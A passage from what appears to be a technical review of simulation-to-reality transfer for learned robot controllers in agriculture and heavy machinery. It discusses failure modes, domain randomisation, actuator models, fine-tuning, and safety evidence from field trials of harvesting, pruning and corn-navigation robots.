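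Similarly, averages in the corn trials hid a place where one system nearly always failed. Over whole rows, the policy of Tommaselli and colleagues collided about as often as an established camera-based system. But when the team tested both on the 8.7 m gap in the left row, the learned policy got through without a collision in 14 of 15 runs, and the older system in only 1 of 15. The older system steers by points it locates in the image, and these became unreliable in the gap. Its failures clustered about 8 m into the gap.

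Outdoor drones show a milder version of this problem. *Towards autonomous photogrammetric forest inventory using a lightweight under-canopy robotic drone* (2025) reports 16 test flights under a forest canopy, of which 15 succeeded. All seven flights in the easier forest succeeded, five of them without an emergency stop. In the denser forest, one of nine flights failed and none was smooth. The drone detected thin, dry spruce branches too late, and in the failed flight it hit one.

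Training, like testing, covers rare situations poorly, so a policy learns little about them. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) examined a network that controls a simulated car on a motorway in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. In the standard simulator, the car in front rarely brakes hard. The team made it brake hard every time and gave the network's car the weakest brakes that the specification allowed. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although every run started from a position in which it could have avoided the crash.

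Training a policy on more emergencies may not make it safe, even if it then passes every test. The team trained a second network with cars that could start an emergency stop at any moment, and it had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with hard braking. A verification tool that searches all possible inputs still found 11,059 groups of situations in which the network could choose an unsafe action. When the team ran simulations from these situations, 4,852 ended in a crash even in ordinary traffic. The test runs missed these crashes because they started from other situations.

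### Things the simulator leaves out

Domain randomisation can vary only what the simulator models. If a simulator has a parameter for the grip of the ground but doesn't include grass, for example, randomisation can vary the grip but not the height of the grass.

The most detailed outdoor record of such failures comes from a machine that is not a farm robot. Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, trained a policy on 46 km of computer-generated trails and then sent a two-wheeled robot down a real mountain bike trail in Zurich. They sorted 67 runs by what ended them:

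| What ended the run | Runs |
|---|---|
| The robot left the trail | 23 |
| A wheel slipped on dry gravel | 20 |
| The robot hit something narrow, such as a root or a thin trunk | 14 |
| The map of the ground ahead was wrong | 10 |

Some of the mapping errors came from tall grass. The robot could have ridden through it, but its software mapped the grass as solid, so an open path looked narrow or blocked. The policy made the mapping worse by leaning the robot's body back for balance at speed, which tilted the laser scanner upwards and left fewer measurements of the ground. In training, the policy received the shape of the terrain directly from the simulator, so it probably never lost any information by leaning back.

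Jenelten and colleagues conclude that what the policy could perceive limited the robot more than the physics of riding did. The 20 slips on gravel occurred despite training with conservative friction values, and they fit this conclusion because the policy had no input that distinguished loose gravel from firm ground. A better tyre model would have helped only by teaching the policy to ride more slowly everywhere.

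Differences between simulated and real physics can alone make a policy fail more often on a real robot. The same team built an indoor obstacle course and tracked the robot with external cameras, so the test did not depend on the robot's own perception. The policy succeeded in 99% of simulated attempts and 8 of 10 real ones. Ten attempts is a small sample, but if the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of two or more failures in ten would be only about 0.4%.

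Ordinary objects also cause farm robots to fail. *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (2025) reviews 130 videos of picking attempts and traces the failures mainly to perception and to the vacuum system that holds the fruit. In some attempts, the arm located the apple and approached it correctly, but a leaf or thin branch kept the suction cup from sealing. A simulator with apples and no leaves would count those attempts as successes. In the corn trials, fallen stalks and bumps tilted the robot sharply and threw it off course. Tommaselli and colleagues name such physical failures as the main limitation of their system. The policy had little chance to learn about them in a simulated world of upright cylinders.

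### Policies that exploit the simulator

Reinforcement learning keeps whatever raises the score, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. If an error makes a manoeuvre look safer or faster than it is, training will favour that manoeuvre. The policy will avoid manoeuvres that look worse than they are, so those errors cause nothing more than missed opportunities. The situations a trained policy seeks out are therefore likely to be ones where the simulator is too optimistic. This also makes the cost bound harder to satisfy, because W is an average over those situations.

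Jenelten and colleagues trained a specialised racing policy on a digital copy of the Zurich trail. On the upper section, it averaged 9.8 m/s in simulation, faster than the real robot's top speed of 8 m/s on a flat indoor floor. Policies trained on a single trail also seemed to memorise where the difficult turns were, probably from nearby landmarks. The digital copy had no vegetation, and simplifying it had smoothed away small rocks and roots. The team did not test the specialised policy on the real trail, where they expected it would probably fail.

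The motorway network learned to rely on full braking power because its simulator always supplied it, although the specification allowed less. Prebet and colleagues also found that in the simulator's original settings, the braking command could make the car speed up, because it only lowered the target speed by one step. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, the command reduced the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerated towards it.

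A simulator can also make a safe policy look unsafe. In 221 cases, the team's simulated car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could, which their proof had ruled out. The simulator's time steps caused these crashes, which disappeared when the steps were made finer. A crash in simulation is therefore not always the policy's fault, and developers who try to remove every crash may be training the policy to compensate for the simulator's numerical errors.

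For example, if a farm robot's simulated arm can pass through leaves, training will favour the shortest route through the foliage, and on a real plant the arm will strip the leaves off. The policy is still taking the route it learned in simulation, which the developers left open by accident.

### Harms that nobody counted

Both bounds on real cost assume the same safety cost in the simulator and in the field. If that cost counts only collisions, a policy with a low cost can still do other kinds of damage, however accurate the simulator is.

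Suppose a spraying robot incurs a safety cost only when it touches a person. A policy that drives the robot half a metre past a worker with its nozzles open has a cost of zero, so it meets its safety limit both in simulation and in the field. The transfer worked, but the policy is unsafe because the developers left spraying close to people out of the safety cost.

In their survey, Kim and colleagues argue that safety should mean more than avoiding collisions. A robot should also keep the steps of a task in the right order, stay in states from which it can recover, and stop when continuing without a person is no longer justified. For example, a robot that starts to turn before folding its spray boom has performed each step correctly but in the wrong order. They also warn against treating success at a task as evidence of safety. The lettuce arm, for instance, reached nearly all its targets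 but sometimes left its safe path.

No cost function will list every harm, and listing too many can keep the robot from working. For example, a policy penalized for every bent leaf may learn to stand still because that incurs the smallest penalty.

### Perception errors that last

Developers often model a sensor's mistakes as independent from one camera frame to the next, which makes perception look far safer than it is. Suppose a detector misses a person in 10% of frames, and the robot takes ten frames during the last second in which it could still stop. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten frames is one in ten billion. If the misses all come from mud that covers part of the lens 10% of the time, the average error rate is still 10%, but the chance of missing the person in all ten frames is one in ten.

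A safety proof can fail to hold in the field if it relies on an inaccurate model. In *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained 12 networks to steer a one-tenth-scale car around a hallway corner using 21 laser distance measurements. A verification tool proved that seven of the networks would keep the car at least 0.3 m from the walls throughout a 7-second run. The proofs relied on a model in which each laser beam measures the true distance to the wall.

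The team then tested the networks on the real car. With most reflective surfaces covered, the seven verified networks completed 64 of 70 runs without hitting a wall. With the surfaces uncovered, some of the scanner's beams bounced away, and it registered open space where there was a wall. Five of the verified networks still completed 9 out of 10 runs safely. The other two, which had each completed 9 out of 10 before, fell to 2 and 0. Two networks that the tool had failed to verify completed 8 out of 10.

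Ten runs per network is a small sample, but a drop from nine to zero is unlikely to be bad luck. The proof was valid for a hallway without reflections, and it did not show which networks could cope with reflections. However, the tool had to divide the starting positions into much smaller intervals to finish verifying the two networks that later failed. The team interprets this as a sign that a network may be sensitive to small changes in its input.

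### Small risks, repeated

A robot that has a serious failure in 0.1% of its runs will look excellent in any ordinary trial. Over 1,000 independent runs, or 100 days at ten runs a day, the probability of at least one serious failure is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 63%. To keep that probability below 1%, the failure rate per run has to be about 0.001% or less. Demonstrating this at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

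Real failures tend to cluster. Suppose the average failure rate is still 0.1%, but only because every run fails on the one day in a thousand when the field is flooded. The chance of any failure over the same 100 days is now only about 10%, but on a flooded day the robot fails up to ten times unless somebody notices and switches it off. Identical robots in the same district would fail together.

Risk can also build up within a single run. Kim and colleagues describe how an early error in a long task may stay hidden until a later contact with an object. A picking arm that grips a truss slightly off-centre may have no trouble until it swings round to the crate, and a test that checks each movement separately would pass all of them.

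### What better simulation can fix

Better simulation can largely fix the problem of reflections in the hallway. Ivanov and colleagues removed five laser beams near the corner in simulation and saw crashes much like the real ones, but they could not train a network that withstood the fault. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) used recorded scans to train a model that predicts which beams will fail at which positions. They then added a component that cleans up the scans, and proved the car safe with the simulated faults included.

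That repair needed recordings from the place where the car had crashed. A building with different metal surfaces would need new recordings, and presumably so would a greenhouse with different glazing. Improving the simulation helps with some other kinds of failure much more than with others.

| Cause of failure | What better simulation can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions outside the assumed range | Cover more soils, slopes and delays | Measure the grip under the robot today |
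| An average that hides a bad field | Include more rare fields and give a result for each | Show how common such fields really are |
| Missing variables | Add grass or fallen stalks once somebody has noticed the need | Add what nobody has thought of, or let a sensor detect what it can't resolve |
| Exploited simulator errors | Remove the errors that developers find | Ensure that training won't find another |
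| Uncounted harm | Calculate the harm once developers define it | Decide which harms matter |
| Lasting perception errors | Reproduce faults from recordings | Predict faults in places without recordings |
| Repeated small risks | Help developers lower the risk per run | Prove that a very small risk is equally small in the field |

Developers need measurements from the real field to address most of the gaps in the last column. With enough measurements, they can even do without an accurate simulator. Tangri and Calliess propose a test that uses real data from an older, safe policy to decide whether to deploy a new one, and its guarantee holds however inaccurate the simulator is. The guarantee assumes that real conditions stay the same from one run to the next, but conditions in a growing crop may change within a week.

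## Which methods help a policy transfer, and how do they work?

Developers can make the simulator more like the real machine, or train a policy that tolerates the remaining differences. Most projects do some of both, and a few then continue training on the real robot.

### Measuring the machine

System identification means measuring a real machine in order to set the parameters of its simulated model. Developers start with equations whose form they trust, send the machine a varied series of commands and record how it responds. A program then searches for the parameter values that bring the model's predictions closest to the recording:

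$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_t \big(y_t - \hat y_t(\theta)\big)^2$$

Here y<sub>t</sub> is the measured response at time t, ŷ<sub>t</sub>(θ) is the model's predicted response with parameters θ, and θ̂ is the set of best-fitting parameters. A good fit can be an accident, so careful developers also compare the model with a recording they did not use for fitting.

Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, describes the steering of a research tractor with two measured numbers:

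$$\tau\,\frac{d\delta}{dt} = \delta_{\text{cmd}}(t - T_d) - \delta(t)$$

The wheel angle is δ, and δ<sub>cmd</sub> is the angle the controller commands. The dead time T<sub>d</sub>, before the wheels start to respond, was 0.43 seconds. The lag τ, the time they then take to cover 63% of the change, was 0.73 seconds. At 1 m/s, the tractor travels 1.16 m during the two delays.

These numbers strongly affect how well a policy performs. Oksanen took a network trained by reinforcement learning for a slightly shorter tractor, with a dead time and a lag of only 0.2 seconds each, and ran it on the simulated research tractor. The tractor strayed more than 2 m from the path in 352 of 512 tests. The network's corrections suited faster steering, so on this tractor they took effect late and kept it swinging from side to side. After up to 20 million further training steps on the measured model, the network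 failed on none of the paths.

Oksanen also adapted the network without retraining it, by having two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, rewrite its 253 weights with feedback from at most 25 simulated evaluations. One repaired network failed on none of the 512 paths, and the other failed on one. The models' controllers also steered the real tractor without anyone intervening. Without simulator feedback, only two of Fable's ten attempts produced a network that completed every path.

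Even a few measurements of the real system can help a policy transfer. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) trained policies to control a simulated pendulum, with a second simulator standing in for reality. The true mass was 2.0 and the true length 1.5, but the starting guess was 1.0 for both. Policies trained on the guess scored −771 (closer to zero is better). Ten measurement runs raised the score to −344, and forty more added almost nothing.

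The parameter estimates remained poor. After fifty runs, their distance from the true values had fallen only from 1.12 to 0.64. Good policy performance is therefore weak evidence that the simulator's parameters are right, which is a problem if someone later uses them in a safety proof.

### Learning how the hydraulics respond

Hydraulics are harder to describe with a couple of numbers, because oil compresses, hoses flex and several cylinders may share one pump. Developers can instead train a neural network, called an actuator model, on recordings of the machine. It uses recent commands and measurements to predict the next movement or force. In the simulator, the policy issues a command, the actuator model predicts how the hydraulics would respond, and the physics engine moves the simulated machine accordingly.

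*Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) traces the idea to 2019 research on four-legged robots and cites a later use on an excavator's hydraulic arm.

A network is not always the best choice. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model*, simplified the physics of a hydraulic cylinder into a formula with four unknown coefficients:

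$$\Delta f = k_1 e - k_2 f - k_3 v + k_4\,e\,f_{\text{opp}}$$

Δf is the change in the cylinder's force f over one time step, e is the distance to the commanded position, and v is the cylinder's speed. The factor f<sub>opp</sub> is the size of the force when the force points against the command, and zero otherwise. The k<sub>1</sub> term builds up force towards the commanded position, k<sub>2</sub> represents pressure loss, and k<sub>3</sub> represents the oil's resistance. The k<sub>4</sub> term corrects the force in a hard impact, which can push the cylinder against its command.

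The team fitted the coefficients to 20 seconds of walking by a four-legged robot weighing over 300 kg. In later walks, the formula's torque predictions were off by 4–6% on average when the torque was substantial. Three neural networks trained on the same 20 seconds were off by 16–33%. The networks also failed during reinforcement learning, because a simulated robot keeps falling while it learns to walk and the recording contained only ordinary walking.

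The real robot walked at 1 m/s on a flat indoor floor with a policy trained on the formula. With a policy that commanded torques and was trained without any actuator model, it kept its balance at 0.4 m/s but lost it at higher speeds. The team has not tested how accurate the formula remains as the hydraulics wear, which would matter on a farm machine used for years.

### Training on many versions of the world

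Measurement always leaves some uncertainty, and the ground can change after anyone has measured it. Domain randomisation deals with this by varying the simulator during training:

1. Draw a value for each uncertain parameter, such as friction, mass or delay, from a chosen range.
2. Run the current policy in a simulator with those values and record the rewards.
3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning.
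4. Draw new values and repeat.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, writes the goal as:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J(\pi_\theta;\,\xi)\big]$$

θ now stands for the policy's own weights, ξ is one set of simulator parameters, p is the distribution they come from, and J is the total reward that the policy can expect in that version of the world. This is again an average, which can hide a rare world where the policy fails. Pessimistic versions of the method, such as the one by As and colleagues, try to correct this.

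The number of randomised simulators matters as well as their variety. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies for a four-legged robot, one trained in 128 randomised simulators and the other in 8,192. The two did about equally well in simulation, but the first was less stable and scored much lower on the real robot, a difference the developers could not have predicted from the simulated scores.

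### Choosing the ranges

The usual advice is to measure the real machine's parameters and then randomise the simulation around those values. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends this for tasks that need precision, and suggests testing the policy on settings not used in training. If recordings of the real machine exist, developers can also fit the whole distribution of simulation parameters to them, so that training concentrates on plausible values. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses this approach.

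Another option is to start with narrow ranges and let a program widen them as the policy improves. This also helps training succeed. According to *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large variations can make learning diverge, so the paper's method starts widening the ranges only once the policy succeeds often enough.

If the ranges are too narrow, the policy relies on details that the real machine doesn't share. If they are too wide, it becomes cautious or mediocre. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compared three settings for a walking humanoid robot, training each policy in one simulator and testing it in another. With narrow ranges, such as friction and mass within 20% of their normal values, the typical error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s. It fell to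 0.20 m/s with ranges of 40% and rose to 0.27 m/s with 60%.

A braking example shows where the caution comes from. Suppose a robot drives at 3 m/s, its brakes respond after half a second, and the friction coefficient in training varies from 0.1 to 0.8. The robot needs 6.1 m to stop on the slipperiest ground and 2.1 m on the best. If it can't sense the grip, it has to brake 6.1 m before every obstacle to be safe across that range, and a farmer may find it too cautious to be useful.

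Randomising over wide ranges also works less well than measuring. When Rizvi and Tomar randomised over the whole plausible range without measuring, the pendulum policy scored −749, hardly better than the −771 for training mostly on the wrong guess, even though the range included the true values. Once they had measurements, randomising by 50% around the estimates made the score worse every time. They point out that their test favoured measurement, because the simulator had the right equations and only two numbers were unknown. They expect randomisation to help more when the simulator leaves out some of the physics.

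Ordinary randomisation can still leave a policy unprepared for soft ground, which is normal for a farm robot. The three humanoid policies trained this way had experienced many friction values but never soft ground. All three fell within six seconds in a simulation with soft, uneven ground and altered feet. They had walked well on the laboratory floor, but all of them fell on a real gym mat 6 cm thick when the robot carried extra weight.

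Cha and colleagues had more success with a less specific kind of variation. At the start of each practice run, they gave a small neural network random weights and added its output to the forces on the robot. Because the output depended on the robot's posture and motion, it could act a little like a spring, a sticky joint or a yielding floor, without anyone modeling those things. Half of the simulated robots trained without these forces so that the policies would also learn a normal gait. All the policies trained this way crossed the mat.

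Varying more parameters doesn't always help. Jenelten and colleagues randomised the strength of their bicycle robot's motor response and found no clear benefit on the real robot.

### Noise, pushes and familiar inputs

Simulated sensors are less noisy than real ones, so developers usually add a small random error to each reading. A policy trained this way can't rely on differences too small for a real sensor to measure reliably. Many developers also push the simulated robot at random, which teaches the policy to recover from states it would otherwise rarely reach.

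These additions are easy to make but crude. *NavBench* (El-Hariry, Richard and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for a boat, a small wheeled robot and a floating platform with varied mass, noisy commands and random pushes. The policies worked on the real machines, but still performed worse in wind, on sloping floors and when friction changed. Brief random pushes don't reproduce the steady pull of a slope in one direction.

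Developers can help a camera-based policy transfer by randomising the images it trains on. Williams and Polydoros varied the lighting, the camera's position and angle, and the positions of the fruit for their strawberry-picking arm. The policy worked in a cluttered laboratory that was not part of its training. It grasped the ripe plastic strawberry in 95% of attempts when no unripe ones hung nearby, but in only 50% when there were five. Its success rate did not fall this way in simulation. Often the gripper narrowly missed and set the target swinging, which varying the lighting in training does not prevent.

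Developers can also avoid the problem by giving the policy an input that looks similar in simulation and in the field. Tommaselli and colleagues use row maps for corn, and other crop robots use optical flow, the apparent motion of the image. Such inputs leave out differences in colour and texture, but they also leave out other information. A map of crop rows, for example, doesn't show a person standing between them.

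### Continuing to learn on the real robot

Fine-tuning means continuing to train the policy on data from the real machine. It can correct errors that nobody thought to simulate, but it can also ruin a policy that worked.

The danger comes from the critic, a second network that many learning methods use to estimate how much future reward an action will bring. The critic learned its estimates in the simulator, and some are too high for the real world. Training pushes the policy towards the actions the critic overestimates. These actions lead the robot into unfamiliar situations where the critic is even less accurate, so the policy gets worse with each round.

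As, Tirumala and colleagues found a fairly simple remedy in more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a model race car. They keep old data, or collect some with the unchanged policy before learning starts, and mix it with new data from the robot. They also update the critic 20 times for each policy update and keep the policy updates small. This gives the critic time to adjust before the policy acts on the critic's mistakes. The arm had often failed to grasp a cube, but it succeeded almost every time after roughly ten minutes of practice. None of the three robots improved when the researchers updated the critic and the policy at the same pace.

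People still had to reset the robots and keep them safe. Dropping a cube does no harm, but practicing among crops would damage some of the plants. *SLowRL* (2026) reduces the risk with a recovery policy that enforces safety limits during training, and adjusts only a small part of what the network has learned. On a four-legged robot, it cut fine-tuning time by 46.5% compared with a standard method, with almost no safety violations.

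Fine-tuning also raises a safety problem that performance figures don't show. Any change to the weights produces a new policy, and the tests and proofs for the old one don't automatically apply to it. A robot that learns every night would therefore need a new safety case after each update.

### A five-tonne loader on two wheels

The heaviest machine in this group of studies is a 5-tonne John Deere 332G, a construction loader that steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. Its hydraulic drive has much in common with a tractor's. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (Lorentz, Egli and colleagues, 2026), policies trained entirely in simulation rock the loader back and forth until it tips onto its front wheels, then balance it there and drive it around.

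The team started without a model of the loader. They measured its dimensions with a tape measure and found its mass and centre of mass with truck scales. For the hydraulics, they recorded about 1.5 hours of driving with steps, ramps and waves of different sizes in the command signal. That was enough to train a policy that could balance. Another 20 minutes of data, recorded while the loader balanced, improved the policy slightly.

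The actuator model is a network with three layers of 32 units. It predicts the wheel speed 0.02 seconds ahead from the last 1.8 seconds of commands and wheel speeds. This history is necessary because the wheels respond to a command about 0.24 seconds late. The team drove the loader with the same commands on the ground and with its wheels in the air, and the wheel speeds were almost identical. The network could therefore ignore the load on the wheels, which a model for a tractor pulling a plough could not do.

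The randomisation was surprisingly narrow. In each practice run, the loader's inertia varied by up to 10% and its centre of mass by up to 2 mm along one axis and 2 cm along the other. The arm angle varied between 29° and 31°. The team didn't vary the loader's total mass, but they did vary that of a 100 kg electric robot on which they tried the same method. Random forces of up to 1,000 N, about 2% of the loader's weight, pushed on it during training. The simulated sensors had random noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.6° for the tilt angle. Policies trained without sensor noise did not work reliably on the real machine.

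The choice of inputs also helped transfer. The policies receive the loader's tilt, how fast it is tilting, its wheel speed and recent commands, which are all far easier to simulate than a camera image.

During the tests, a bar at the back stopped the real loader from tipping over backwards, and small wheels protected the bucket if it tipped forwards. Lorentz and colleagues left both out of the simulator's collision model so that the policy couldn't learn to use them. If the simulated loader could have rested on the bar, training would probably have rewarded it for doing so, making the bar part of the manoeuvre instead of a protection against mistakes. Early in training, the policy did learn to steady the loader on its own rear underside, which the team discouraged with a gradually increasing penalty.

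The trained policies kept the loader balanced while its arm moved, and drove it on two wheels over bumps 75 cm high, although they had trained only on flat ground. A conventional controller, which repeatedly plans ahead with a simple model of the loader, balanced equally well but couldn't cross the bumps. The team credits domain randomisation for the difference. That is plausible, but the two controllers also used different models of the hydraulics, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

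### Why these results are not a guarantee

In simulation, all 1,000 test runs of the swing-up succeeded, but success there only meant tilting far enough for the balancing policy to take over. On the real loader, the machine also had to end up balanced on its front wheels. The team repeated this test with the arm at different angles, which the policy could not sense:

| Arm angle | Within the trained range? | Successful swing-ups | Failure rate could be as high as |
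|---|---|---|---|
| 28° | No, 1° below | 11 of 11 | 24% |
| 31° | Yes, at the upper edge | 12 of 12 | 22% |
| 34° | No, 3° above | 11 of 14 | 47% |

The last column gives the highest true failure rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence, assuming independent trials. In all three failures, the loader swung too far and the bucket hit the ground. Lorentz and colleagues explain that raising the arm increases the machine's inertia, which makes the swing harder to stop. If the arm angle made no difference, there would be about a 5% chance of all three failures falling among the 14 trials at 34°. The trials alone therefore only suggest that the angle matters, but the added inertia makes such an effect credible.

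This is strong evidence that a policy can transfer to a heavy hydraulic machine, but much weaker evidence of safety. Even in the best row of the table, the data can't rule out a failure rate of one in five. The trials also provide little evidence of how the policies would perform with cold oil, worn tyres or another loader of the same model, and none of how they would behave around people, whom they have no sensor to detect.

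The trained range doesn't mark the limits of safe operation either. The policy worked 1° below the range and sometimes failed 3° above it, and nobody knows where between 31° and 34° the failures begin. Domain randomisation trains the policy at sampled points in a range, which doesn't prove anything about how it behaves between those points, let alone outside the range.

Mathematical bounds on performance loss in transfer exist, but they are far from practical for a tractor. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, earlier work bounds how much performance a policy can lose when the real world matches one of N candidate simulators. The bound grows in proportion to N³ log N, so going from 10 to 100 candidates makes it about 2,000 times looser. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) adds that all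 such bounds known to its authors require a finite set of possible actions, whereas steering and braking commands usually vary continuously.

A simple check might have helped the loader more than a better bound. The machine had an arm-angle sensor that the policy didn't use. A rule that allowed swing-ups only between 29° and 31° would have prevented all three failures, but it would also have blocked 22 successful attempts and left the 12 trials at 31° as the only real evidence that the permitted manoeuvre works.

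## What have trials on real crops shown?

Robots with simulation-trained policies have cut greenhouse lettuce, picked strawberries, positioned a pruning tool in orchards and driven through corn, all without further training on the real machine. These trials are good evidence that such policies can do farm work, but weaker evidence about safety, because the teams counted completed tasks much more carefully than harm and several trials were small.

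A success rate from 14 trials is only a rough estimate. The Wilson formula gives the range of true success rates that fit such a result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 10 successes in 14 trials, the range is 45% to 88%. The 14 branches are in one orchard and share the same weather, tree shape and robot set-up, so the trials are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

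### A safe path, but only in simulation

Hydroponic lettuce grows in rigid channels, and a harvesting tool has to come in from the side and cut the stem just above the channel. Bashir and colleagues trained a policy for the last 18 to 28 cm of that movement. A fixed rule first brings the arm to a starting posture near the plant. The policy then commands the arm's six joints 30 times a second. Its input is 42 numbers, including the joint angles, the position of the target and the height of the wrist and tool above it.

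The team counted a path as safe only if the wrist and the tip of the tool never dropped more than 2 mm below the height of the target. During training, any dip below that height lowered the reward, and a dip of more than 5 cm ended the run. Reaching the target by a safe path earned a bonus about ten times as large as simply reaching it.

The team then removed parts of the reward one at a time, retrained the policy, and tested each version on the same 200 simulated targets:

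| Reward used in training | Reached the target | Kept to a safe path | Did both | Dip exceeded in 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.0% | 92.5% | 92.0% | 2.1 mm |
| Without path-safety terms | 89.0% | 69.5% | 63.5% | 26.8 mm |
| Without corridor terms | 100% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 14.3 mm |
| Without smoothness terms | 98.0% | 88.5% | 87.0% | 4.5 mm |

The corridor terms reward the tool for advancing along a straight horizontal line to the target. Without them, the policy reached every target and stopped a median of 25 mm away instead of 32 mm, but more than a quarter of its paths were unsafe. A developer who compared the two policies only on success rate and accuracy would have chosen the more dangerous one.

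Removing the path-safety terms did the most harm and also made the arm miss more targets, so in this case safety did not reduce performance. The team trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training. Even the complete version safely reached only 29 of 37 targets (78%) at one edge of its workspace, compared with about 95% in other directions.

The team first tested the policy on the real arm at 150 set positions, without a camera or crop. It reached 142 of them, while three conventional motion planners reached between 120 and 132. When the planners reached a position, they typically ended within 2 mm of the target, compared with about 10 mm for the policy.

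Reaching a target on the real arm meant only that the tool ended within 20 mm of it. Bashir and colleagues write that the policy maintained all safety criteria, but their physical results don't include path safety or any check against the plane, so the 92% figure applies only to simulation. Someone could probably still calculate path safety for the real arm from the joint angles and tool position, which the team recorded 100 times a second.

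The team measured how smoothly the arm moved. Near the target, its jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) was 40–73% lower than the planners'. The team warns that low jerk is not evidence of collision safety. Some of the smoothness came from a filter on the commands and from separate software that limits acceleration and halts the arm if it exceeds a threshold. That software protects against sudden movements but wouldn't prevent a slow push into a channel.

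In the greenhouse, the robot used a camera to locate the plants and made 144 attempts to harvest lettuce. It reached 136 plants, cut 124, kept hold of 111 and put 108 in the basket. The team reports a complete-harvest rate of 86.1%, but that is the share of plants cut. Under their test protocol, a harvest is complete only if the lettuce ends up in the basket, so the rate is 75%. Of the 36 failures, 28 came after the policy had brought the tool to the plant, so a better policy alone would not raise the harvest rate much.

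*Robotic Strawberry Harvesting with Robust Vision and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bashir, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that picked real strawberries in a greenhouse. It used a simpler policy that moves the same type of arm to a commanded position. A vision network finds each fruit and averages 15 estimates of its location. In trials with 281 strawberries, the arm reached 96.6% of its targets and the complete system harvested 84.3%.

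The strawberry policy's inputs describe only the arm, the target and the previous command, so it cannot steer around a leaf or an unripe fruit. A robot can evidently harvest most of its targets without this ability, so its harvest rate is poor evidence that it handles the plant gently.

### Easier branches outdoors

A pruning robot must bring a cutter to a chosen spot on a branch at the right angle, among trellis wires, posts and other branches. In the simulator built by Jain and colleagues, a run succeeds if the branch lies between the blades within 7 cm of the chosen spot and the cutter is within 30° of the ideal angle in two directions. The run ends there, before any cut. The policy uses the spot's position, the arm's posture and the apparent motion in wrist-camera images to set the cutter's velocity twice a second.

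The team trained the policy using both trial and error and more than 4,000 successful movements for each type of tree. A motion planner had computed these movements with perfect knowledge of the simulated branches. Over three training runs, the combined method succeeded on apple trees 47.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.4% for trial and error alone, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Copying the planner's movements alone succeeded less than 5% of the time, partly because the planner used information that the policy's camera can't provide.

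Safety was a small part of the reward. A successful run earned 3 points, and the policy lost 0.1 points for every half-second step, the same amount for hitting a trunk, post or wire, and 0.01 for touching a small branch. The reward therefore did little to encourage a slow detour around a post.

In tests on 3,000 simulated cutting points, the final policies succeeded 49.9% of the time on apple trees and 46.0% on cherry trees. Collisions ended 27.4% of the apple runs and 24.0% of the cherry runs. A planner with perfect knowledge found collision-free paths to 93% and 95% of the same points, respectively, so most of these collisions were avoidable in principle. Jain and colleagues note that many involved parts of the arm that the wrist camera can't see. The small penalty for collisions may also have contributed.

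The robot succeeded on 10 of 14 apple branches and 5 of 14 cherry branches outdoors in Washington state, over two days of fog, sun and light rain. The team chose branches, mostly on the outside of the canopy, that the arm could reach and that suited the policy's training, and they describe the results as a likely upper limit. On an apple tree in the laboratory, the robot succeeded on 9 of 10 similarly easy branches and 7 of 15 branches chosen for variety. A conventional planner that used a 3D model built from camera images succeeded on 4 of the same 15, but with so few trials the difference could easily be luck.

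An operator with a game controller stopped a run if a damaging collision seemed imminent. A stopped run counted as a failure, so this did not inflate the success rate, but nobody could measure how hard the arm would have hit. The published shares correspond to 14 failures in the 38 trials with easier branches. Two were collisions, six ran out of time, and six happened because the arm stopped itself.

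The real arm stops itself near a singularity, a posture in which a small movement of the tool would require very fast movement of a joint. The simulated arm had no such protective stop and moved smoothly through these postures. The stop became one of the two main causes of failure on the real machine because the policy had never had to work with it. This gap should be fairly easy to close by adding the same stop to the simulator.

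The robot was also slow, averaging 41 seconds per successful run, while a human pruner makes about one cut a second. Pressure to speed it up will probably make it less safe, because a faster arm hits harder and gives an operator less time to react.

### Sixty-one collisions and one gap

Tommaselli and colleagues' robot never completed a row of flowering corn without a collision. It collided 3 to 8 times in each of its 12 runs, 61 times in total, and travelled at most 38.9 m without a collision. In 12 more runs among harvested stalks, it averaged 4.8 collisions per run, which was not significantly different. If collisions occurred at random at the flowering-stage rate, the robot would complete a 74.6 m row without one about once in 160 attempts.

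During training, a collision cancelled the reward for that step and ended the run, so the robot lost all the reward it could still have earned. That loss didn't depend on how hard the robot hit, so training penalized brushing a stalk as much as breaking it.

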